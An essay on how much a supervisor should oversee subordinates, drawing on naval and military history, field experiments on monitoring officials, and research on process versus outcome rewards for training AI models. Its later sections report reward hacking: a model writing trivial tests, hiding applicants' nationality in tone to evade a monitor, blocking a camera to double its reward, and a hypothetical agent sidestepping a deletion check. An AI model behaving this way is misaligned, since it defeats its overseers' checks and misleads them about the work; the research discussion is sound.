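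Lincoln had good reason to want his own source of information, but his direct orders had mixed results. In 1862 he tried to trap the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson in the Shenandoah Valley by telegraphing instructions to separate Union forces. One general hesitated, another was delayed, a third arrived too late, and Jackson escaped. Tilley blames the generals. The plan may also have required closer timing than anyone could arrange by telegraph, and we can't tell from the result alone which explanation is right. Once Lincoln found a general he trusted, Ulysses S. Grant, he gave him broad guidance and left the fighting to him.

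The naval quarantine of Cuba in October 1962 is a stronger case for close control. President Kennedy wanted to stop Soviet weapons from reaching the island without starting a nuclear war, and he and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, insisted on deciding which ships the navy would stop. Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through without a search. The first ship the navy boarded was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter on charter to the Soviet Union. Boarding it showed that the United States would enforce the quarantine, and avoided a confrontation with a Soviet crew.

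Navies often leave captains free to act unless a superior objects, a practice called command by negation. But a captain off Cuba could not know what Kennedy was trying to signal to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a single exchange of fire could have had consequences far beyond his ship. The decisions were also few and slow enough for the president to consider each one. These conditions matter more in judging the president's close control than the peaceful outcome, which proves little because Khrushchev had already told ships carrying weapons to turn back before the quarantine took effect.

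### When subordinates used their freedom badly

Officers left to themselves also make disastrous decisions. In early September 1914, German headquarters told Alexander von Kluck's First Army to follow behind its neighbour and guard the flank facing Paris. Kluck thought he could still catch the retreating French, so he pressed ahead. When a French army attacked his exposed flank, he turned to face it and opened a gap between the two German armies. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and the Germans retreated from the Marne. A headquarters in closer touch with Kluck might have prevented this.

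Poor equipment, as well as doctrine, gave Kluck some of his freedom. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, whose title uses the German term for mission command, the German Second Army had no wire connection to its corps until after one of the first large battles of the 1914 campaign, and the cavalry's radios had a very short range. An army that cannot send detailed orders has to leave many decisions to its officers, whether or not its doctrine favors this.

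Historians have reason to doubt that the German army practised mission command as consistently as its admirers suppose. German officers argued over the idea in the 1890s, and its opponents feared that units free to choose their own methods would lose cohesion under fire. In the Second World War, as Singer notes, Hitler bypassed the army's own staff and sent highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front. Those orders are among the best-known examples of the opposite of mission command. The army's successes and failures under either method also depended on training, equipment and the strength of its enemies, so they are weak evidence for or against mission command itself.

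During PQ 17, officers used their freedom both well and badly. As the hours passed and no German ships appeared, Broome hinted to Hamilton that he should be sent back, signalling that he was always ready to go. Hamilton did not send him, which Tovey later condemned. Meanwhile Lieutenant Gradwell, a former barrister in command of a small trawler, led three merchant ships 20 miles into the ice. The crews painted the upper works white, hid there for nearly two days and eventually reached port.

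### What a list of remembered disasters can prove

Most of these stories survive because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often intervention does harm. Suppose a headquarters sends 200 orders during a campaign. Ten cause disasters, and the rest help a little or make no difference. Historians will study the ten, and their readers may conclude that intervention usually does harm, although only 5% of the orders did. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when a case's outcome affects whether it is recorded.

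Some successful interventions are hard to recognise even in a full history. The signal that sent Tovey back towards the *Tirpitz* in March 1942 was a good intervention, but the torpedoes missed, so few people remember it. People also tend to blame an officer with a free hand for his own blunders, but blame a distant superior's blunders on the practice of commanding from a distance. Much of the testimony comes from people who resented the interference, including Svechin and many of those Singer interviewed.

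The German side of PQ 17 shows how the choice of cases can shape the lesson. Hitler forbade the *Tirpitz* to attack until his forces had located the British aircraft carriers, and he did not give it permission to sail until the morning of 5 July. This was tighter and more distant control than Pound's. Yet Germany destroyed most of the convoy while losing five aircraft, so people don't cite it as a warning against micromanagement.

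*Home Waters and the Arctic* gives some sense of the missing cases. It says that London intervened very often during the Russian convoys, and that Pound often told individual ships what course to steer or how fast to go. If there were that many interventions, most probably did little direct damage, though they may have taught captains to expect instructions. Superiors also tend to intervene when an operation is already in trouble, so even a full count of orders and results would make intervention look worse than it is. Manual approval may look worse for a similar reason, because developers keep it for dangerous work.

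A single well-documented case can still establish how a failure happened. The signals of 4 July survive with their times, as do accounts of how the recipients interpreted them. They show that a headquarters with better information does not necessarily give better orders. Estimating how often its orders do harm would take a record of every order that changed a subordinate's plan, the plan it replaced, and some way to judge what that plan would have achieved, which a navy cannot test by sailing the same convoy again. A company that supervises AI agents can come much closer to making such an estimate, because its software can save both the action the agent proposed and the one the supervisor chose, and can often run both on a copy of the system.

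## Closer monitoring of governors, officials, drivers and astronauts

Economists have come closer than military historians to this kind of comparison. They have studied decades of colonial salaries, thousands of public projects and a few experiments that randomly assigned officials to different kinds of supervision. Most of these cases involved no disaster, so the choice of cases distorts the lesson less. They also show that people who expect close supervision start to work differently, which the company could miss if it only replayed an agent's actions on a copy of the system.

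### Why a superior might do better by knowing less

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A minister who signs whatever her officials give her has formal authority, but the officials have real authority. She may be right to sign, because she has little information and might choose something worse.

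In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are good. With probability *E* the superior learns enough to choose her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, if he has found one, which happens with probability *e*. His favourite differs somewhat from hers and gives her only a share α of what her own would. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she gets

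E + (1 − E) × e × α

as a share of the most she could get. The subordinate's research affects the choice only when she hasn't learned enough to decide for herself, so the more she learns, the less reason he has to investigate.

For example, suppose his favourite project is worth 80% as much to her as her own. Suppose also that he always investigates successfully if she never overrules him, and that *e* falls by as much as *E* rises, so *e* = 1 − *E*.

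| How often the superior knows enough to decide | Value to her if he investigates less as she learns more | Value to her if he always investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 80 |
| 25% of the time | 70 | 85 |
| 50% | 70 | 90 |
| 75% | 80 | 95 |
| Always | 100 | 100 |

A superior who knows enough half the time does worse than one who never looks, and she does better only if she knows enough over 75% of the time. This result depends on how well her interests match her subordinate's. If his preferred option were worth only half as much to her as her own, closer oversight would help at every level. The subordinate's response in the table is invented to illustrate the mechanism, and real subordinates may react much less.

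A superior's promise to leave subordinates alone is hard to believe, because once she knows better she will want to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole therefore argue that she can gain by taking on more subordinates than she can watch properly, since being too busy makes the promise believable. She can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from hers may withhold information that would help her overrule him.

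The model covers decisions where nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where both sides know what counts as misconduct and more checking makes people behave better. By this reasoning, monitoring should work better on a teacher who skips school than on an official who has to work out how to get a clinic built.

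### Governors at the end of a wire

The British Empire seems a good place to look for these effects because the telegraph let officials in London question distant governors quickly. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a letter to India took four to six months by sailing ship before the 1830s. After a British company completed the submarine route in 1870, a telegram from London reached Bombay in six hours.

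In the undated working paper *The Agency Problem of Empire*, Hill looks for the effect in governors' pay. An employer who can't watch an official may pay him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he fears losing the job. A telegraph would let London dismiss a bad governor sooner, so he would lose more pay, and London could deter him with a smaller premium. If London used pay this way, salaries should have fallen as the cable reached each colony. Hill argues that cable companies mostly connected colonies in their order along the route, so the timing had little to do with how any governor behaved.

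Using 2,581 salary observations from 1864 to about 1910, Hill finds that governors earned £34 less after connection, with a standard error of £30. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about £93 to a rise of about £25. Even a £93 cut would be less than 5% of the average salary in the Caribbean, the worst-paid region. Hill concludes that London did not rely on high pay to control governors. Instead, in colonies with many settlers, it gave them a power over domestic policy that most people in the empire lacked, and they could watch the governor on the spot.

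This test looks at how London paid governors, so it can't show whether they governed better once London could reach them. Salaries may also have been slow to change for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. One of Hill's examples suggests that speed alone might not have helped much, because a faster connection would also have delivered false reports sooner. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the governor of the Cape, and a colleague falsified reports to make the Zulu kingdom look like a military threat. The war that followed cost Britain £4.9 million and killed thousands of people, most of them Zulu.

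In *Communicating Empire*, Fletcher (2012) compared telegrams with letters and memos and found that the telegraph did not transform Ceylon's colonial government. Letters between Ceylon and London took about a month each way, so the governor usually acted first and London approved or disapproved afterwards. A telegram could arrive in about four hours, and historians had assumed that London used telegrams to prevent mistakes. But officials still put most important business in letters, which had room for argument and fitted the Colonial Office's filing system.

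A banking crisis in 1884 shows how a governor could escape supervision even when he could telegraph London. On 3 May the Oriental Bank Corporation suspended payments, which made its 3.2 million rupees of circulating notes worthless. Rice dealers began to accept only silver. The governor reached Colombo on 5 May and promised that his government would stand behind the notes, and within five days trade was almost back to normal. He telegraphed London about the bank's failure on the day he decided to guarantee the notes, but did not report that decision until 10 May. He explained that a few hours' delay would have been disastrous and that a telegram could not convey the danger. Someone at the Colonial Office asked in the margin why he had concealed his plan.

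Fletcher suspects that the governor wanted to keep his independence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he kept real authority by leaving his superior uninformed. His decision seems to have turned out well, but that doesn't show whether London would have made a worse one.

The telegraph also let people complain about officials. In March 1886 two merchants in the port of Trincomalee telegraphed the governor that a government agent was using horsewhips to enforce a ban on shop awnings. They said the shops would stay closed until the governor intervened. A letter might have taken a week, and custom would have required them to send it to a lower official. The governor told his secretary to ask the agent for the facts and warn him against unnecessary force. Fletcher found no record of how the dispute ended, but the governor had learned of a complaint that the agent had little reason to report.

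### Making it cheaper to ask or cheaper to know

Better technology can also move decisions down a hierarchy. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, contrast ambassadors with nurses. Ambassadors once decided matters as serious as war and peace but now mostly take instructions from home. Nurses can now diagnose and treat many complaints that once needed a doctor.

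Bloom and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the cost of learning to solve a problem with the cost of asking someone who already can. Suppose one kind of problem comes up at a factory ten times a year. Asking headquarters costs £30 each time, or £300 a year, while training the plant manager to handle it costs £200, so the company trains him. If a better communication link cuts the cost of asking to £10 each time, or £100 a year, asking becomes cheaper. If a good database then cuts the cost of training to £50, he should decide for himself again.

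The researchers tested this on 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and seven European countries. They asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with software that combines the company's records, and about 0.19 less in firms with an internal communication network.

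Firms that already trusted their managers might have chosen different technology, so Bloom and colleagues looked for outside influences on the choice. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of the records software is based. Firms farther away were less likely to use such software and tended to give plant managers less autonomy. This supports the idea that the technology caused the difference, although distance could affect autonomy in other ways. The study measured who made decisions, not whether the decisions were better.

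### Officials who must satisfy a monitor

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed how Nigerian government organisations managed their staff and collected engineers' independent assessments of how far the organisations had completed 4,700 projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed less. In an earlier version (2014), which covers 63 organisations, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy went with 18% higher completion, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring went with 14% lower completion.

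Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but neither study shows that monitoring causes the pattern. Rasul and colleagues (2017) describe the Nigerian results as partial correlations, meaning links that remain after accounting for other measured differences. A ministry with failing projects might well tighten its monitoring, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring helped. The measure also combines monitoring with incentives, so it can't show which of them matters.

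An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, avoids the first problem. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with about 600 officials who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper, for public offices. A separate government accounts office had to approve the paperwork for each purchase before it released the money. The researchers gave some officials, chosen at random, more freedom. These officials got cash they could spend without prior approval, and the accounts office could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

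The officials with more freedom paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. They saved more where the accounts office had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. A second group could earn bonuses for buying well. The bonuses had little effect on average but helped where the accounts office did not cause delays.

This is strong evidence that requiring approval for each step can make results worse, because the researchers judged the officials by the prices they paid. It is weaker evidence for Aghion and Tirole's explanation. Officials with more autonomy did spend more time on purchasing, as the model predicts, but a supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more however hard the official works. An accounts office with the same powers might have done much less damage if it had been prompt and honest.

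### Drivers who obey the clock

Most American truck drivers who carry goods may drive for no more than 11 hours after ten consecutive hours off duty. Drivers used to record their time on paper, which was easy to falsify. From December 2017 the government required most of them to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and logs when the truck is moving.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking companies with large ones, many of which already used electronic logging devices before a US rule required them. After the rule took effect, drivers at small companies broke the limits on hours much less often. But the study found no matching fall in accidents, and inspectors caught these drivers speeding and driving unsafely more often. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so those who can no longer hide extra hours have a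 reason to drive faster.

Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the device made drivers obey a rule they already understood, which was as much as it could reasonably do. It measured one factor in safety and left another, the driver's speed, to the police. Bloom and colleagues mention a related argument that better measures of a worker's results let an employer delegate more, because pay can depend on those results, while better measures of how he works encourage the employer to keep control.

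### Teachers, roads and checks that worked

The best-known success for monitoring comes from rural Rajasthan, in India. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied 113 schools with one teacher each and gave 57 of the teachers a camera. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on the pictures. These teachers' pay depended on how many days the photographs showed them at work. They were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for teachers without cameras, and their pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

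The cameras checked teachers' attendance rather than what the children learned. But the only teacher in a school has to be there to teach, so it was hard for teachers to attend without doing some good. The experiment also changed teachers' pay, and the researchers' analysis suggests that teachers responded strongly to the money, so it would be wrong to credit the cameras alone.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested a check on results in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Officials in some villages learned beforehand that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the villages claimed to have spent. Making an audit certain reduced the missing money by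 eight percentage points, from somewhat under 30% of spending.

The threat of a later audit changed what officials did during construction, without anyone having to approve each load of gravel. Judging results can therefore influence the steps as well. Project leaders in villages expecting an audit also adapted by hiring more of their own relatives. Auditors could object to missing sand more easily than to the hiring of a relative who had done the work.

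Aghion and Tirole's distinction fits much of this evidence. Teachers knew they should be at school, and village officials knew they should not steal, so checking could improve their behaviour even if the checkers knew no better than they did. The buyers in Punjab had to find a good price, which an accounts office could not do by inspecting forms. The distinction fits the truck drivers less well. They knew the rule and obeyed it more often when monitored, but checking compliance with a known rule improves the final result only if the rule covers most of what matters.

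### The astronauts who did not go on strike

The last crew of Skylab, the first American space station, worked to a very closely supervised schedule. Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue, none of whom had been in space before, arrived in November 1973 and stayed for 84 days. Planners on the ground divided their days into timed tasks and sent up the instructions by teleprinter. At first, the planners expected roughly the pace that the experienced previous crew had reached. The new crew fell behind, made mistakes while hurrying, and had little time to recover when a job overran.

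NASA (2020) explains in *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 "Strike" in Space* that the astronauts did not go on strike. According to a popular story, they turned off the radio and went on strike for a day, and Harvard Business School published a teaching case titled *Strike in Space* in 1980. Gibson recalled that the astronauts had begun taking turns to listen to the ground, and that a mix-up left nobody listening for one orbit, about an hour and a half. They also had scheduled days off, when they could reasonably do as they liked.

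At the end of December Carr told the controllers that the schedule was too tight, and the two sides discussed it frankly over the radio. The planners stopped filling mealtimes and evenings, and moved many routine chores to a list the crew could work through when it suited them. Jobs that depended on the station's position, such as photographing a particular place on Earth, still needed exact times. The crew worked better afterwards and finished a demanding programme.

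No second crew kept the old schedule for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the change. By the end of December the astronauts had also had six weeks to get used to weightlessness and learn where everything was. But the division of work makes sense either way, because ground controllers knew when the station would pass over a volcano and the astronauts knew how long it took to find a missing tool.

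At the start of the mission, Pogue was sick, and he and Carr agreed not to tell the ground. An onboard recorder picked up the conversation, controllers read the transcript, and Alan Shepard, the head of the astronaut office, rebuked them. Despite constant contact with the crew, controllers learned of the sickness from a record that the astronauts had not made for them.

### What carries over to an AI agent

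An AI agent need not resent it when the shop's developer refuses 50 of its commands, and it has no career to protect by waiting for orders. If it investigates the double charges just as thoroughly however often she overrules it, the right-hand column of the table applies, and learning more always helps her. One of the main reasons for leaving human subordinates alone would then not apply to the agent. But learning more always helps her only if she intervenes just when she knows what is best, and the bail judges and hiring managers who overruled their algorithms often did not know.

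Problems on the supervisor's side remain with AI agents. A developer who approves commands she doesn't understand is like the minister who signs everything, and the agent has the real authority. An approval that arrives hours late can delay an agent, just as slow approval delayed a purchase in Punjab. The developer also still has to choose between having the agent ask her and giving it the knowledge to decide. Writing down how the shop's payments work lets the agent settle more questions without her, whereas a quicker approval button only makes asking easier.

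Adapting to whatever the supervisor checks does not require resentment or fear either. A model can learn in training to satisfy a measure instead of its purpose, and an agent might do something similar within a single task just by following its rules. Suppose the developer's software requires approval for any command that deletes records. To finish the job, the agent might overwrite the duplicates with blank entries, which needs no approval but loses the same information, even if it isn't trying to deceive her. A better check would examine the result, as Olken's engineers did when they dug into the road. The software could count the usable payment records before and after each change, whatever command the agent used, and keep the change from becoming permanent if any were missing.

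## Feedback on steps or on results when a model is trained

What trainers reward partly determines whether an agent learns to fix a problem or merely to satisfy a check. Trainers can reward each step of the agent's work (process supervision) or only the result (outcome supervision). Researchers have compared the two in experiments and proofs, and some of their findings are the strongest technical argument for judging every step.

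### A right answer from wrong steps

Suppose a model solves a problem in *n* steps. Process supervision gives it *n* rewards, r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, while outcome supervision gives it one, R. For mathematics problems, R is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Theorists often assume instead that R is the total of step rewards that the trainer can't see individually:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

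A short problem shows what a single reward can miss. A shop sells 12 gift cards at £15 each and refunds two of them. How much money does it keep? The answer is £150, and a model might reach it like this:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct figure | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales: 12 × 15 = 170 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | Refunds: 2 × 15 = 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | Money kept: 170 − 20 = 150 | 150 | 1 |

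The two errors cancel, so the outcome reward is 1. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and learns from their rewards, that reward makes everything in the attempt more likely, including "12 × 15 = 170". Process rewards would reinforce only the subtraction. Some trainers count every step after the first mistake as wrong, so they would give the subtraction 0 too.

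### Two experiments with mathematics problems

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in a blog post for supervising the process AI systems follow, because systems optimised only for results may adopt strategies that people find hard to understand. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cites this argument and adds a related one. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gains no reward from later changes in what its users want.

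Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school word problems. One version of their model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, and another was trained to imitate people's complete worked solutions. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times, and the researchers took either the most common answer or the one selected using a reward model, a second model trained to predict which solutions or steps are correct. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in each version's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

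| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

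Feedback on results alone produced almost as many right answers as feedback on steps, and it needed only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. But the model reached more of those answers by faulty reasoning. In one problem, it did the sums correctly and got the right answer, 12, after writing that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The raters often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step, so the last column is imprecise. The figures in the first two rows would be 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one objection were enough. The model that learned from final answers did worse by either standard.

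The reward model trained on results did surprisingly well at judging individual steps. It agreed with people's judgments of them 85% of the time, but with its own training labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to results that people like. For example, manipulating a customer might improve her satisfaction score.

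A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The researchers, at OpenAI, paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels scored many solutions to each of 500 test problems by the estimated probability that every step was correct. The solution it scored highest was right for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

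These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The researchers then used their best step-trained reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. The models that learned from steps still did better than those that learned from results, whatever the amount of data. Among the models that learned from results, those whose labeller rejected solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, like the gift-card one, did better than the rest, but still worse than the models that learned where the first mistake was.

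Lightman and colleagues tested how well a reward model picks out good solutions. They deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment can't show how much that training would have improved the model. Leading models have since mastered both sets of problems, so these results now matter mainly as evidence about the two kinds of feedback.

### How much a result can teach

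Step labels carry more information than a final score, but they are expensive, so it matters whether a trainer could get the same information from more results. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under a certain condition, learning from results is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels. The number of examples needed may rise with the length of the task, but not exponentially.

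Their method works out the missing step rewards from each run's total score. If a run with steps A and B scores 5 points and a run with steps A and C scores 3, step B must be worth 2 points more than step C. With enough overlapping runs, the trainer can find the step rewards whose totals best fit the scores and then train the model as if somebody had scored every step.

The condition is that each step the newly trained model would take appears often enough in the data. Theorists call this coverage. They measure it by a number *C*, the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation and how often that happens in the data. With *m* runs, the error in predicting the new model's average reward is at most proportional to

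n^(3/2) × √(C ÷ m),

leaving out a factor for how many possible reward rules the trainer considers. Four times as many runs therefore halve this limit on the error.

The condition is much easier to meet than it sounds, because the data only have to include the individual steps rather than whole sequences. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. Any particular sequence of ten choices appears in about one run in 1,024, but each individual choice appears in half the runs, so *C* is only 2.

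Learning from results can still take far more runs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares the two kinds of feedback for tasks where the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. For a task with n steps, the number of runs in the worst case grows with n⁴ under outcome supervision, while the known minimum under process supervision grows with n³. For a task as long as the 200-step payment repair, that could mean about 200 times as many runs. But each of those runs needs one label instead of 200, so by these formulas the total number of labels is about the same. If software can check a result but only a person can check a step, rewarding results is much cheaper.

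### When results teach too little

Adding up step rewards is a poor description of many tasks. If one wrong step ruins the result, then R is the product of the step rewards,

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. On average 99 of the steps are correct, but the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. A trainer who rewards the number of correct steps may therefore get work that is nearly all correct and still fails.

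Rewarding only complete success can also require far more training runs, because failures reveal little. Imagine a combination lock with two possible settings at each position, which opens only if every setting is right. Ren and Xie proved that for tasks like this, a trainer who sees only results may need more than 260,000 runs to get within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible success rate when there are 20 steps, and more than 268 million when there are 30. With a reward for each step, a single run would reveal the whole combination. Without one, nearly every run fails, and a failure doesn't show which settings were wrong. Coverage isn't the problem, since random data contain each correct setting half the time.

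A model lacks coverage when it hardly ever produces the right steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer. Outcome rewards worked efficiently on problems the model could already solve some of the time. If it did little better than guessing, the number of attempts needed could grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, someone guessing a six-digit code is right about once in a million attempts. But if a trainer checks each digit separately, the guesser needs at most ten tries per digit, or 60 in all. Process rewards avoid the exponential growth in much the same way.

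Results can be uninformative even when a task is short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that when a model gathers its own data as it learns, results are again almost as good as step rewards under a condition similar to coverage. But they also constructed two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed to learn from results grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward.

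Results also become less informative about early steps as tasks get longer, because a model may recover from a bad start or slip after a good one. Emadi calls the distance from the end over which results remain informative the critical horizon. His example is a chip factory that tests 10,000 finished wafers. If each production stage passes on 85% of the signal about earlier quality, the tests can be used to judge stages up to about 47 steps from the end. At 90%, this rises to 72. Making several attempts from the same starting point helps only a little, because the attempts tend to resemble each other. To judge steps beyond the horizon, the trainer needs some feedback from partway through the work.

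These proofs help explain why training on results has worked so well despite the warnings. Companies usually start from a model that already solves some of the problems, so some of its attempts earn a reward. Process rewards should help most on long tasks that the model almost never completes. However, the proofs use simplified mathematical models and mostly describe worst cases.

### Why DeepSeek trained R1 on results

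The proofs also assume accurate step rewards, which are hard to achieve in practice. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming mainly from results that software could check, such as whether an answer matched or a program passed its tests. Its developers tried step rewards without success. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. They also found that a model trained against a learned judge of its steps would exploit the judge's mistakes, and that retraining the judge took extra computing power. Jia and colleagues cite R1 as a reason to doubt that process supervision has a basic statistical advantage.

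Some trainers get step rewards from results instead. They let a model finish the same task many times from a given point and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds 50% of the time before a step and 60% after it, the step's reward is the difference, 0.1, which theorists call the advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage can serve as a step reward without changing which behaviour is best. Rewarding the 60% itself also credits the step for the good position that earlier steps created, and can make training favour the wrong behaviour. Both methods are process supervision in form, but all their information comes from outcomes, so no person has to judge any step.

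In 2026, rewards for checkable results are still an important part of how companies train models to reason. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe these rewards as particularly successful in mathematics and coding. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards teach a model anything new or mainly make it more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. Leading companies publish few details of how they train their newest models, so outsiders can't say how much they also use feedback on steps.

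### How a model can exploit rewards for steps

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to earn high rewards that its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Rewarding every step does not necessarily prevent this. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passes them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and the second on how many of those tests the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same expected output, which made the second step easy. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

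In this case, a person grading one step at a time could have given both steps full marks, because the simple tests were correct and the program passed them. The fault was in how the first step affected the second.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a change in what the model learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step *i* favours the action that leads to the highest total,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

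In their method, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, training favours the action with the highest

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards no longer count towards earlier actions. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and the program then earns another 1 point after simple tests but 0.6 after thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both steps, so it favours simple tests by 2 points to 1.6. MONA counts only the point for the tests, which is the same either way, so training does not favour simple tests, and an overseer who values thorough ones can use A to favour them.

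In the experiment, training with MONA produced lower measured rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning but better programs, judged by the thorough tests. Both methods used the same step rewards, so the finer feedback alone was not enough. The improvement came from not crediting earlier steps for later rewards.

In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt.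 When the researchers changed the nationality on an application, the model's decision often changed too. This did not happen with MONA, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

Training against a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever is penalised. But the loan experiment doesn't clearly show this, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

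The third experiment tested longer plans in a simple grid world, where an agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed only one block in.

### What MONA costs

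A model trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies that would have worked but that the overseer couldn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced it, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. The researchers expect MONA to yield less measured reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", but they don't estimate how much useful performance would be lost on realistic tasks. The loss should be greatest where the reward is accurate, as in Go, and MONA may even improve real performance where the reward is badly flawed, as it did in the programming experiment.

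Adding errors to the overseer's approval in the grid world made an agent trained with MONA less reliable at the task. Letting the agent learn from rewards a few steps ahead restored its performance, but letting it learn from rewards too far ahead brought back the trick with the camera.

The overseer must also judge a step by whether it seems useful, without waiting to see how it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers fed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. Step rewards that trainers compute from results, such as the advantage, also bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

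MONA also doesn't stop a model from cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Trainers can make steps small enough for a person to judge, but that person must understand them. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. Methods such as debate and critique may help people judge individual steps, but MONA would be safe with such systems only if those methods worked well.

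### Labelling a step is easier than approving it live

The experiments show that people's judgments of individual steps can be valuable, but not that a person should approve each action of a working agent, because the people in these studies had a different and much easier job.

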